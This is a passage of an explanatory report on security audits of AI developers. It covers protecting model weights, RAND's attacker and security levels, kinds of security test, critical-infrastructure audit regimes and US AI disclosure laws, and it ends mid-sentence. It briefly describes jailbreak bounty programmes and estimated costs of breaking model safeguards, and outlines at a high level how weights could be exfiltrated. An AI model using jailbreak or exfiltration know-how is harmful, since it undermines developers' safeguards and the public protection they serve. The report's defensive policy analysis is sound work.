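# Cybersecurity audits of AI developers: vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and incident-response exercises as evidence

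## What a security audit of an AI developer examines

A cybersecurity audit of an AI developer is an independent examination of whether the company protects its models, and the computers that hold them, as well as it claims to. Testers attack or examine the company's systems and record what happens. An auditor compares those results, along with documents, logs and interviews, with a stated requirement and judges whether the company meets it. One firm may do both jobs. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They place audits under "compliance verification", the part of a regime that checks whether firms follow the rules.

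### What the developer has to protect

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, set an AI developer apart from other technology companies. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model with enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, centres on the difference between the cost of producing the weights and the cost of using them. Producing them takes vast computing power, data and research; RAND cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 alone. RAND put the cost of running the models of the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

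Weight theft is also harder to recover from than a service outage. When a company's servers fail, engineers restart them and the harm stops growing. After a theft, the company still has its file and the service runs as before, so quite possibly nobody notices. Changing every password does nothing to the copy, which its holder can duplicate, sell, or strip of the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, considers this last risk more damaging than the lost intellectual property. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; it cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Recovery makes up a good part of ordinary security work but is of little use against this loss, so developers have to rely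 more on prevention and early detection.

Take an invented developer with a weight file of 1 terabyte (TB). A training cluster, a large group of linked processors, produces the file. A model-serving system of 400 machines, or nodes, loads the weights and answers customers' requests through a public application programming interface (API). The developer also rents capacity from one outside cloud host. Each of these places needs protection for its own reason:

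- The training cluster holds unfinished versions of the weights, and an intruder there could alter the model as well as copy it.
- The model-serving system has to stay reachable from the internet while it has the weights loaded, which limits how far the developer can isolate it.
- The source code is small and many employees need it. RAND points out that the architecture can leave the building in an engineer's head.
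- Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) have little value in themselves, but they open everything else.

Research know-how is even harder to contain because, unlike a terabyte of weights, it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. For this reason, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, treats the techniques behind a model as a separate asset with its own security levels.

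A developer may promise to prevent more than theft. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines the company's security goal as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. RAND's study covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights but not sabotage or outages, so an auditor who uses only RAND's security levels has no criterion for judging whether someone could tamper with a training run.

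### From criterion to conclusion

Before an auditor can test a developer's claim that its model weights are safe, someone has to specify which asset is protected, from whom, and by what means. Anthropic's report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, the company's rules for deploying and securing certain models, follows roughly that order. It covers threat actors, assets and attack vectors, then the chosen security measures, including audits.

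Suppose the invented developer claims that nobody can copy its weights out of storage quickly or unnoticed. The auditor and the developer turn this into an **audit criterion**: no route out of the weight store may carry more than 10 megabits per second, and any attempt to copy a very large file must raise an alert within an hour. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte weight file (8 trillion bits) would take 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, which gives the security team time to act on an alert.

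The tester places a 50-gigabyte file of random data in the weight store and tries to copy it out by every route on an agreed list. The evidence consists of timed network logs, alert records and the settings of the network equipment. Through the main gateway, the transfer runs at only 10 megabits per second, and an alert reaches the security team after twenty minutes. Engineers once set up a link to the cloud host for backups, and over that link the transfer runs at 1 gigabit per second and finishes in under seven minutes without triggering an alert.

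The **finding** is the gap between the evidence and the criterion, which in this case is that neither the speed limit nor the alert covers the backup link. The auditor's **conclusion** from this finding is that the developer does not meet the criterion. The real file would take about two and a quarter hours to transfer out over the backup link. After the developer fixes the link, the tester repeats the attempt, which is called a retest.

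Keeping the steps separate lets a reader see where to object. A reader might object to the test, because 50 gigabytes of random data may set off alarms that an encrypted weight file would not. Or nine days may be too weak a criterion for a company whose security staff take two weeks to investigate an alert, in which case even a flawless pass would have meant little. If both routes had passed, the evidence would have covered only those two routes on the day of the test.

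### Four kinds of test

The copying trial above was designed to test one criterion. Most audits also use four standard kinds of test, which are easy to confuse because they can all involve the same machine. To see how they differ, suppose that the server at the invented developer's end of the backup link runs outdated software.

A **vulnerability assessment** is a systematic search for weaknesses, usually without exploiting them. For example, a tester might scan the developer's network and find a server running outdated software, which the report would probably list among many other defects. The developer learns what to repair, but not whether anyone could get from that server to the model weights.

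A **penetration test** is an authorised attempt to break into defined systems. It checks whether an attacker can use these weaknesses to reach something that matters. The tester works under rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may attack and when they must stop. In this example, the tester breaks into the backup server and finds an access key that opens the weight store, so a minor entry on the scan list becomes the most urgent problem in the company. If the tester had got in and found nothing of use, the entry could have waited.

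A **red-team exercise** runs longer and imitates a particular adversary to test whether that attacker would succeed and whether the developer would notice. For example, the developer asks the team to act like a criminal group trying to steal the model weights, tells only a handful of managers about the exercise, and lets the team choose its route. The team may never touch the backup server, because tricking a contractor into revealing a password turns out to be easier. The team reports how far it got and when, if ever, the security staff detected it.

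An **incident-response exercise** rehearses how a company detects, contains, reports and recovers from an incident, without requiring an actual break-in. For example, the organiser might tell the staff on duty at two in the morning that the backup server is sending out a great deal of data. The staff must then work out who has the authority to cut the link, whether cutting it will take down the public API, and whether anyone has a telephone number for the cloud host that somebody will answer at that hour.

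Updating the server's software would remove the entry from the scan report, but it would not fix the misplaced key or resolve any confusion about who is allowed to cut the link.

### Tests of systems and tests of model behaviour

The word "red-teaming" has a second meaning at AI companies. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of items from its safety roadmap, uses it for testing the safeguards against misuse, partly through a programme that pays outsiders for "jailbreaks", techniques for getting a model to give answers it should refuse. Those testers work as users of the model to get a forbidden answer, while testers in a security audit try to get the weights, the servers or the keys.

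Results from the two kinds of test can look misleadingly similar. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four models. For Grok 4.5, the weakest of them, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. These figures are useful evidence of how the models answer, but not of how hard it would be to copy any of the four weight files. A developer could do very well on safeguards and badly on protecting its weights, or the reverse.

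The two overlap somewhat. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes requests that cause the serving software to run an attacker's commands, and attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers. A tester who types prompts into the public API may therefore be doing a systems test, if the aim is to reach the machine or copy the model. The label "AI security" is not enough to tell which kind of test is meant. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for protecting weights, assessing models' capacity for cyberattack, and containing AI agents. Asking what the tester was trying to obtain is safer than relying on the label.

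### RAND's scales of attack and defence

An audit criterion also has to say how strong an attacker the defences should withstand. RAND's 2024 study supplied the scales that people in the field now use for this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning individual methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories:

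1. running unauthorised code
2. compromising existing credentials
3. undermining the access control system
4. bypassing that system altogether
5. methods specific to AI
6. unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
7. physical access
8. attacks through suppliers
9. human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for attackers in five operational capacity categories, from OC1 (weakest) to OC5 (strongest), on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five categories. As a rule, a measure against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that defends only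 against criminals could ignore them.

The table gives RAND's definitions in short form. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| | Attacker (OC) | Typical resources | Defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely thwarts most opportunistic professional efforts |
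| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but significant access | Likely thwarts criminal syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | Likely thwarts most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

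Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and the testing becomes more demanding. SL1 requires only internal reviews. SL2 requires external reviews and rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. SL3 adds continual penetration testing, including of buildings, and a well-funded outside red team that sees the design and code and also simulates an insider attack. At SL4, testers try to steal the model weights, both manually and with automated tools. SL5 adds an ongoing search for previously unknown vulnerabilities.

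RAND also warns that investing in defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. For example, the invented developer may have excellent software security and still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

RAND admits that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", which is a weakness for an auditor. No single test can confirm a judgement about outcomes such as "likely thwarts most". The listed measures are easier to check, but the result then depends heavily on their wording. For example, SL4 calls for hardware-enforced limits on output rate. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on protecting models that companies use internally, Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth but enforces the limit in its network. That is progress towards SL4, but an auditor applying the measure literally would still have to record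 a gap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun to write an actual standard for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An SL4 rating therefore has much less expert agreement behind it than an SL2 rating.

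### Where developers stand

There are few public estimates of developers' actual security levels, and they rest on little evidence. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were at about the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and that some developers were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish the information.

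A year or so later *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, without explaining how it reached that rating. The essay reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured content system and a separate mistake exposed both information about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model and the source code of another product, and that in April an unauthorised group reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. As the essay describes them, none of these incidents was a theft of weights, so they do not refute the rating. They do cast some doubt on it, because a company is supposed to have misconfiguration and careless supplier access under control well before SL3.

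Sources agree more firmly about SL5, the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not yet achievable, and the Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice among frontier developers falls short of it.

Better estimates would need audits that follow a common method. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for the field, the experts placed developing protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits and helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked the paper with it in mind. The ranking is still weaker evidence that such protocols are needed than it would be from a study without that conflict.

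## How critical-infrastructure regimes test security

Several older industries have shared audit methods, which AI developers lack, and they adopted them for different reasons. Mitch and colleagues trace some of the regimes to interdependence, because power companies rely on one another's electricity and card-payment firms on one another's data handling, so one careless member can expose all the others. Most of the damage from a security failure at a nuclear plant or a chemical works would fall on the neighbours, so the owner has too little reason to pay for preventing it. Governments want contractors to guard sensitive data as carefully as government offices do. The theft of model weights looks most like the nuclear case, because people with no connection to the company could bear most of the harm.

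The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. An industry consortium runs the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for US federal agencies. In the European Union, the largest financial firms must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whose rules for simulated attacks copy an older European framework, TIBER-EU. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme tests British financial firms in a similar way.

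| Regime | What the tests cover | How often | Who tests | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Unauthorised changes to systems; vulnerabilities; recovery plans | Every 35 days; every 15 months; every 36 months | The utility | NERC and its regional bodies, when they check compliance |
| US nuclear regulation | Plant defences, under mock attack; cyber protection | Inspectors concentrate on sites with repeated or serious security events | Mock attackers and NRC inspectors | The NRC; the details of security measures stay secret |
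| PCI DSS | Networks that handle card data | Regular scans | Automated scanners | The regime's overseers |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services | Before authorisation, then regular scans | Assessors and automated scanners | The federal programme, which can suspend an authorisation |
| DORA, on the TIBER-EU model | Critical functions, on live systems | At least every three years | Outside testers at least every third time; otherwise the firm's own, if the authority agrees | The firm and its financial authority |

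The regimes differ most in how hard testers try to break in. DORA's testers spend months attacking a bank's live systems, while scans of card-payment and cloud networks look for known weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues describe these scans largely as a way for overseers to decide whom to examine more closely. The scans cost both sides little, although some card scanners have missed weaknesses they should have found.

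### Checks on a calendar

The electricity duties come with fixed deadlines. MRO's *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements*, a checklist from the Midwest Reliability Organization, one of NERC's regional bodies, sets them out:

- At least every 35 days, a utility compares its systems with their recorded "baseline" configuration and investigates any change that nobody authorised.
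- At least every 15 months, it carries out a vulnerability assessment. This may be "active", which means probing the machines, or a "paper" one that works from documents.
- At least every 36 months, it rehearses its recovery plans in an environment that resembles the real one. Recovering from a real incident counts as a substitute.

An auditor can check duties like these quickly because each leaves a dated record. But the record may provide little evidence about security, since a paper assessment, in which no one probes a machine, satisfies the 15-month duty.

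The 35-day check also depends on each machine having a stable configuration to compare with. That is less certain for virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers and can move between servers. NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve standards that allow for them. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order issued that March, approved eleven revised standards, including the one on configuration changes and vulnerability assessments. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), utilities may adopt them early but need not comply until 2028, nearly four years after NERC's request.

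The same order addresses equipment that cannot do what a rule requires, a problem any auditor of an AI developer will also face. Under the older standards, a utility with such equipment applied for an exception, explained how it would compensate, and waited for approval. NERC proposed letting utilities decide for themselves, provided they documented the limitation and could defend it to inspectors. FERC objected that nobody would then know how often utilities made exceptions. It approved the standards but told NERC to write criteria for exceptions, make utilities report each one, and send FERC an anonymised summary every year.

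Suppose the invented developer's oldest storage servers cannot enforce the speed limit on outgoing data. A reader would learn very little from an audit that recorded a pass "where the equipment allows" unless it also listed the servers the developer had left out.

### A simulated attack on a working bank

DORA's most demanding test is called a "threat-led penetration test" but is a red-team exercise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. The test applies to, among others, the most important banks, central securities depositories, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm whose size or risk does not justify the test. According to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an unofficial copy of the relevant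 article of DORA, firms must carry out the test at least every three years, though the authority may shorten or lengthen that interval for a particular firm.

A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The authority notifies the firm, which has six months to submit a document naming the critical functions the test will cover. A small "control team" inside the firm manages the test. The staff who defend the firm's systems do not know about it.
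2. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The leader of the control team then picks at least three attack scenarios. At most one may rest on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence.
3. The testers attack the live systems for at least twelve weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called "flags". They report progress every week.
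4. Within four weeks of the attack's end, the testers submit a report. Within ten weeks, the defenders submit their own and the two groups replay the attack together.
5. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair and the staff responsible for it. The authority then issues an attestation that the test took place as the rules require.

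The regulation lists crashes, lost data and interrupted services among the risks of attacking live systems, and the control team's leader can suspend the test if one of them becomes serious. The benefit of a live test is that it examines the bank as it actually runs, with its real staff on an ordinary working day. The regulation requires secrecy for the same reason, because defenders who knew a test was coming would be more alert than usual.

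The control team may also give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Without this help, testers might spend twelve weeks without getting past the first barrier and learn nothing about the defences behind it. But reaching the flag with help doesn't show that an outsider could have reached it unaided, so a reader needs to know exactly where the testers were helped.

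Even this test involves far less work than an attack at the top of RAND's scale. The regulation requires an outside team of at least a manager and two testers, who would put in 36 person-weeks over twelve weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, more than 140 times as much. A bank can hire a larger team, and leg-ups and ready-made intelligence save the testers much of the time a real attacker would spend. But if the smallest permitted team failed to reach its flag, that would be almost no evidence that the bank could stop an OC4 attacker.

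The requirement for outside testers is also weaker than it looks, because a firm with permission to use its own staff must bring in outsiders only for every third test. With one test every three years, outsiders might attack the firm only once in nine years. Still, the intelligence provider must always be external and the authority takes part in every phase, so the firm never assesses itself entirely alone.

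### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

A test can only be as informative as the requirement behind it, and regimes write their requirements in different ways.

A prescriptive requirement states exactly what the firm must do. For example, the 35-day configuration check requires the utility to make the comparison in time. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that such rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid, and one thought the rules encouraged firms to tick boxes and assume this made them secure.

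An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, US federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear plants' protection to provide "high assurance" that their activities pose no unreasonable risk to the public. Such rules suit sites that differ from one another. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would mean fencing an open campus, when controlling entry to the building would work better. However, somebody has to judge whether the firm's method is good enough, and two competent auditors may disagree.

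A risk-informed requirement becomes stricter as the danger grows. FedRAMP sorts cloud services into low, moderate and high impact according to the harm a breach could do, so a service that holds health records or police data faces stricter requirements than one whose breach would do less harm. If a service is placed at too low a level, it can pass every test at that level and still be badly protected.

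The invented developer could use all of these types of rule. Its limit of 10 megabits per second on data leaving the weight store is prescriptive, and a tester can check it in an afternoon. A requirement that no criminal group be able to copy the weights is outcome-based, and testing it would take something like the exercise that DORA requires. A rule that applies the limit only to models above a certain capability would be risk-informed. Real regimes also mix the types. The American rules for chemical plants had a risk-informed threshold, applying only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous substances, but they let those sites choose their own measures to meet 18 stated outcomes.

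### The design basis threat

Outcome-based rules are difficult to set because no site can be safe from every conceivable attacker. The NRC deals with this by defining a **design basis threat**, the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. According to the eCFR, sites must design their safeguards against two such threats: sabotage that releases radiation and theft of nuclear material. Some types of site need not defend against certain parts of these threats, such as a bomb arriving by boat.

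The eCFR defines a sabotage threat in which attackers may use violence, stealth or deception and may carry explosives and incapacitating agents. The threat also includes an insider, a cyber attack, and vehicle bombs on land and water, which may coincide with the assault. A plant therefore cannot claim that its guards could handle the attackers by assuming that nobody on the staff would help them.

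The public sees only an outline. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) explains that the specifics of the security improvements ordered in the early 2000s are Safeguards Information, which the law protects from disclosure. NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* says that certain cybersecurity orders are kept out of the published regulations because the information is sensitive. Outsiders cannot compare the attacker with the defences, so they have to trust the regulator's judgement that a plant meets the standard.

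The NRC has changed the threat that plants must defend against when circumstances required it. It did so by order in April 2003, plants rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished reviewing and approving them eighteen months later. The general regulation, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), followed. An order to a limited number of licensees can evidently take effect much faster than a change to an industry-wide standard.

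Mock attackers then test the defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes a round of inspections in which eleven found deficiencies. Almost all were minor, but in one exercise the simulated attack destroyed or damaged a complete "target set", a group of vital plant components. Averaging all the findings would have made the industry's security seem good and hidden the most important result. When an exercise exposes inadequate protection, the plant must add security measures promptly.

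The NRC also collects evidence between exercises. Its *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015) requires plants to report cybersecurity events, partly so that the commission can judge how well their programmes work against attacks "up to and including the design basis threat".

RAND's attacker categories could serve as design basis threats for AI developers. An auditor could choose OC3 and ask whether the invented developer would withstand a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee. The main difference is that the NRC sets the threat for its licensees, whereas a developer that sets its own can choose one it expects to withstand.

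### When firms certify themselves

The cheapest way to check whether a firm meets a security requirement is to ask it, but this method has a poor record. HIPAA, the American law on health information, requires hospitals, insurers and others to protect patients' records. In the early years, the health department relied mainly on these organisations' self-assessments and seldom audited them except after a complaint or a breach. Mitch and colleagues report that when the department began to audit a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread non-compliance, with many organisations lacking basic safeguards for electronic records.

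The Pentagon also let its contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements, but in 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The failings included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), inadequate handling of vulnerabilities, and poor protection of sensitive but unclassified information. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

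People can sign a false attestation in good faith. Small health-care providers told a government review that they struggled to complete the required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. A well-staffed AI developer would have less reason to blame a lack of expertise, but it could still be mistaken. The invented developer's managers might have sincerely attested that nobody could copy the weights quickly because none of them knew about the backup link.

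Both audits covered only samples, and they support the fairly narrow conclusion that a firm's signature is weak evidence that its controls exist. Finding out whether regular audits also lead to fewer breaches would require comparing audited and unaudited firms.

Independent checking is also less effective when the checker has too few staff. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point stood at 60, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that HIPAA audits were too narrow to assess properly how well organisations protected electronic records.

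FedRAMP had a different shortage, because more cloud companies sought authorisation than the programme could process. According to a January 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, some agencies responded to the delays by using cloud services that the programme had not authorised.

GAO found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants thought it no longer applied to them. A plant could have followed the guidance and still learned little about its defences against attackers in 2020. The legal authority for the regime expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

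### What carries over to AI developers

Mitch and colleagues could not identify the most effective regime because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. They also warn that some features of these regimes may be political compromises, not deliberate design. Their comparison covers mainly American regimes and leaves out DORA, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The case for borrowing any particular rule therefore has to rest on whether the reasoning behind it applies to an AI developer protecting its model weights.

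Independent checking easily meets this test. The health and defence audits found gaps in ordinary controls that AI developers also need, such as multifactor authentication, and working on AI doesn't make a company better at noticing its own mistakes. But outsiders need some power to make companies comply. For years NERC's standards were voluntary, and some power companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for legal backing, which Congress granted in 2005. No equivalent body has authority over AI developers.

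Tests of AI developers can also use a named adversary, which the older regimes choose in two ways. The nuclear rules set the same attacker for every plant, which makes results comparable. DORA requires fresh threat intelligence for each firm, which keeps the scenarios realistic. It would make sense to combine the two for AI developers. One RAND category would be the minimum for everyone, so that no developer could choose an easy opponent, and each test would use new scenarios, so that no developer could prepare for last year's attack.

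The small number of frontier developers is mostly an advantage. Mitch and colleagues expect it to allow closer contact and more tailored oversight than is possible in regimes with thousands of members, and an inspectorate of 60 people would be large for this industry. But having so few companies makes confidential reporting harder. FERC can publish a useful anonymised figure on how often utilities claim exceptions. If a handful of AI companies reported their exceptions and only one ran its own data centres, a reader could probably guess which company's exceptions concerned data centres.

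Fixed intervals between checks carry over less well to AI developers, because weights are so easy to copy. Suppose the invented developer followed the electricity rule and checked its configurations every 35 days, and engineers set up the unprotected backup link the day after a check. At about two and a quarter hours per copy, a thief could take the weight file more than 360 times before the next check, and a single copy would be enough. The developer could not recall a copied file the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. In a periodic audit, auditors should therefore check what left the weight store during the whole interval, as well as whether the store is secure today, and the developer has to keep logs detailed enough for them to check this.

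The other difficulty is frequent change. If the invented developer altered its training cluster every week, a vulnerability assessment every 15 months would leave about 65 rounds of changes between assessments. A single test under DORA can also take around fourteen months, not counting the time the authority takes to approve each step: six months for scoping, four weeks for intelligence, twelve for the attack, ten for the joint review and eight for the remediation plan. A firm can work faster than the deadlines, but the cluster might still have little in common by the end with the one the testers first studied.

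Nuclear regulation also ties some checks to events instead of dates. Under one set of rules in the eCFR, a plant must have its security plans, including a cybersecurity plan, in place before it first loads fuel into the reactor. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a check before any new machine receives the weights. The invented developer's tester could repeat the copying trial whenever engineers opened a new route out of the weight store, even if the last full audit had ended just a week earlier.

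## What laws, commitments and proposals ask of AI developers

American AI laws mostly require developers to describe their security, and rarely require anyone to test it. A European financial authority can order a bank to undergo months of simulated attack, but California's AI laws impose no similar duty on AI companies. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Beyond that, the strictest duties exist only in proposals. The most detailed proposals are three hypothetical regimes for AI developers designed by Mitch and colleagues.

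### California's disclosure law

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits and shutdown mechanisms and imposed liability for catastrophic harm, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would restrict every application of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of technological change. He then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for advice.

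The law that followed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains no audit requirement. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A framework that accurately described rather weak protection would apparently satisfy the cybersecurity item.

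The law has more force than this suggests, because a developer must also comply with its own framework. Suppose the invented developer is large enough to fall under SB 53 and writes that an outside firm will attack the systems storing its model weights every year. If it then skips a year, it has broken state law and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. If it had written only that it takes security seriously, the attorney general would have almost nothing to enforce. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

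Outsiders see only part of the evidence. The developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. When it deploys a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Those steps might include a promised penetration test, but the law does not require the developer to publish the findings. California's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally.

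SB 53 does not define "unreleased", which leaves some doubt about which weights the law protects. The term would most naturally cover any weights that the company has not published, including those on the invented developer's 400 serving nodes, but a developer could argue that a model sold through a public API has been released. The definition of a reportable incident is clearer but narrow. Unauthorised copying of weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or one of the kinds of catastrophic harm that the law lists. The invented developer could therefore discover that somebody had copied its entire weight file and have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until the copying caused such harm.

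ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, warns that without third-party verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the governor's expert report, which used the example of the tobacco industry to argue that companies can distort public understanding of the evidence, so independent checks are necessary.

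This objection is particularly strong for security, because the company itself may be misinformed. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about a framework's implementation but excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. That exception might cover managers who did not know about the backup link. The law also protects employees who report violations, but that helps only if an employee has noticed the problem.

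*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and a dozen colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that legislators who act too early may entrench bad policies, so it makes sense to let companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and to have government bodies verify the claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. The law already lets companies design their own practices for securing model weights, but verification still depends largely on what a company chooses to have tested.

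### Auditors without compulsory audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that may help supply the missing verifiers. One of them, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The trade publication CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry, with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

The other, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and develop procedures for suspending one. Grounds for suspension must include lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity, which is sensible because its files on a developer's weaknesses would be very useful to anyone who stole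 them.

The bill explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California, and the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers still have an incentive to pay for an audit, because a court hearing a claim that a developer's model caused harm must treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods, governance and funding, but the bill does not require the report to include what the IVO found at any particular developer.

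An audit under SB 813 could still check compliance with SB 53. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which must address the security of its model weights. Those security controls therefore seem to fall within SB 813's definition. An IVO could test whether the invented developer had carried out the measures it described, but only if the developer invited it to.

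### Illinois, New York, Washington and Brussels

According to Ziosi's report, California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

An annual audit may not include security testing. While the Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature, CIO Dive described the audits as covering "model safety issues". An auditor could examine how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities and read its security policy without trying to copy a file out of the weight store. The audits' value as evidence about theft will depend on whether auditors include weight security in their criteria, and whether they test the controls or only check that documents describe them.

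The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Failing to follow it would not itself break any law, unlike breaking an identically worded promise in an SB 53 framework.

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based at least on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this measure in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The measure concerns the danger a model poses, and the code covers protection against theft in a separate security commitment and an appendix. An auditor needs both parts, because a company can measure its model's abilities carefully and still leave the weights exposed.

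### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Most leading developers had published frameworks before any law required them. METR compared twelve in December 2025. All twelve had some provision for accountability, and all except the South Korean company Naver's included measures to protect model weights.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a similar plan. When a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability, the company owes stronger protection:

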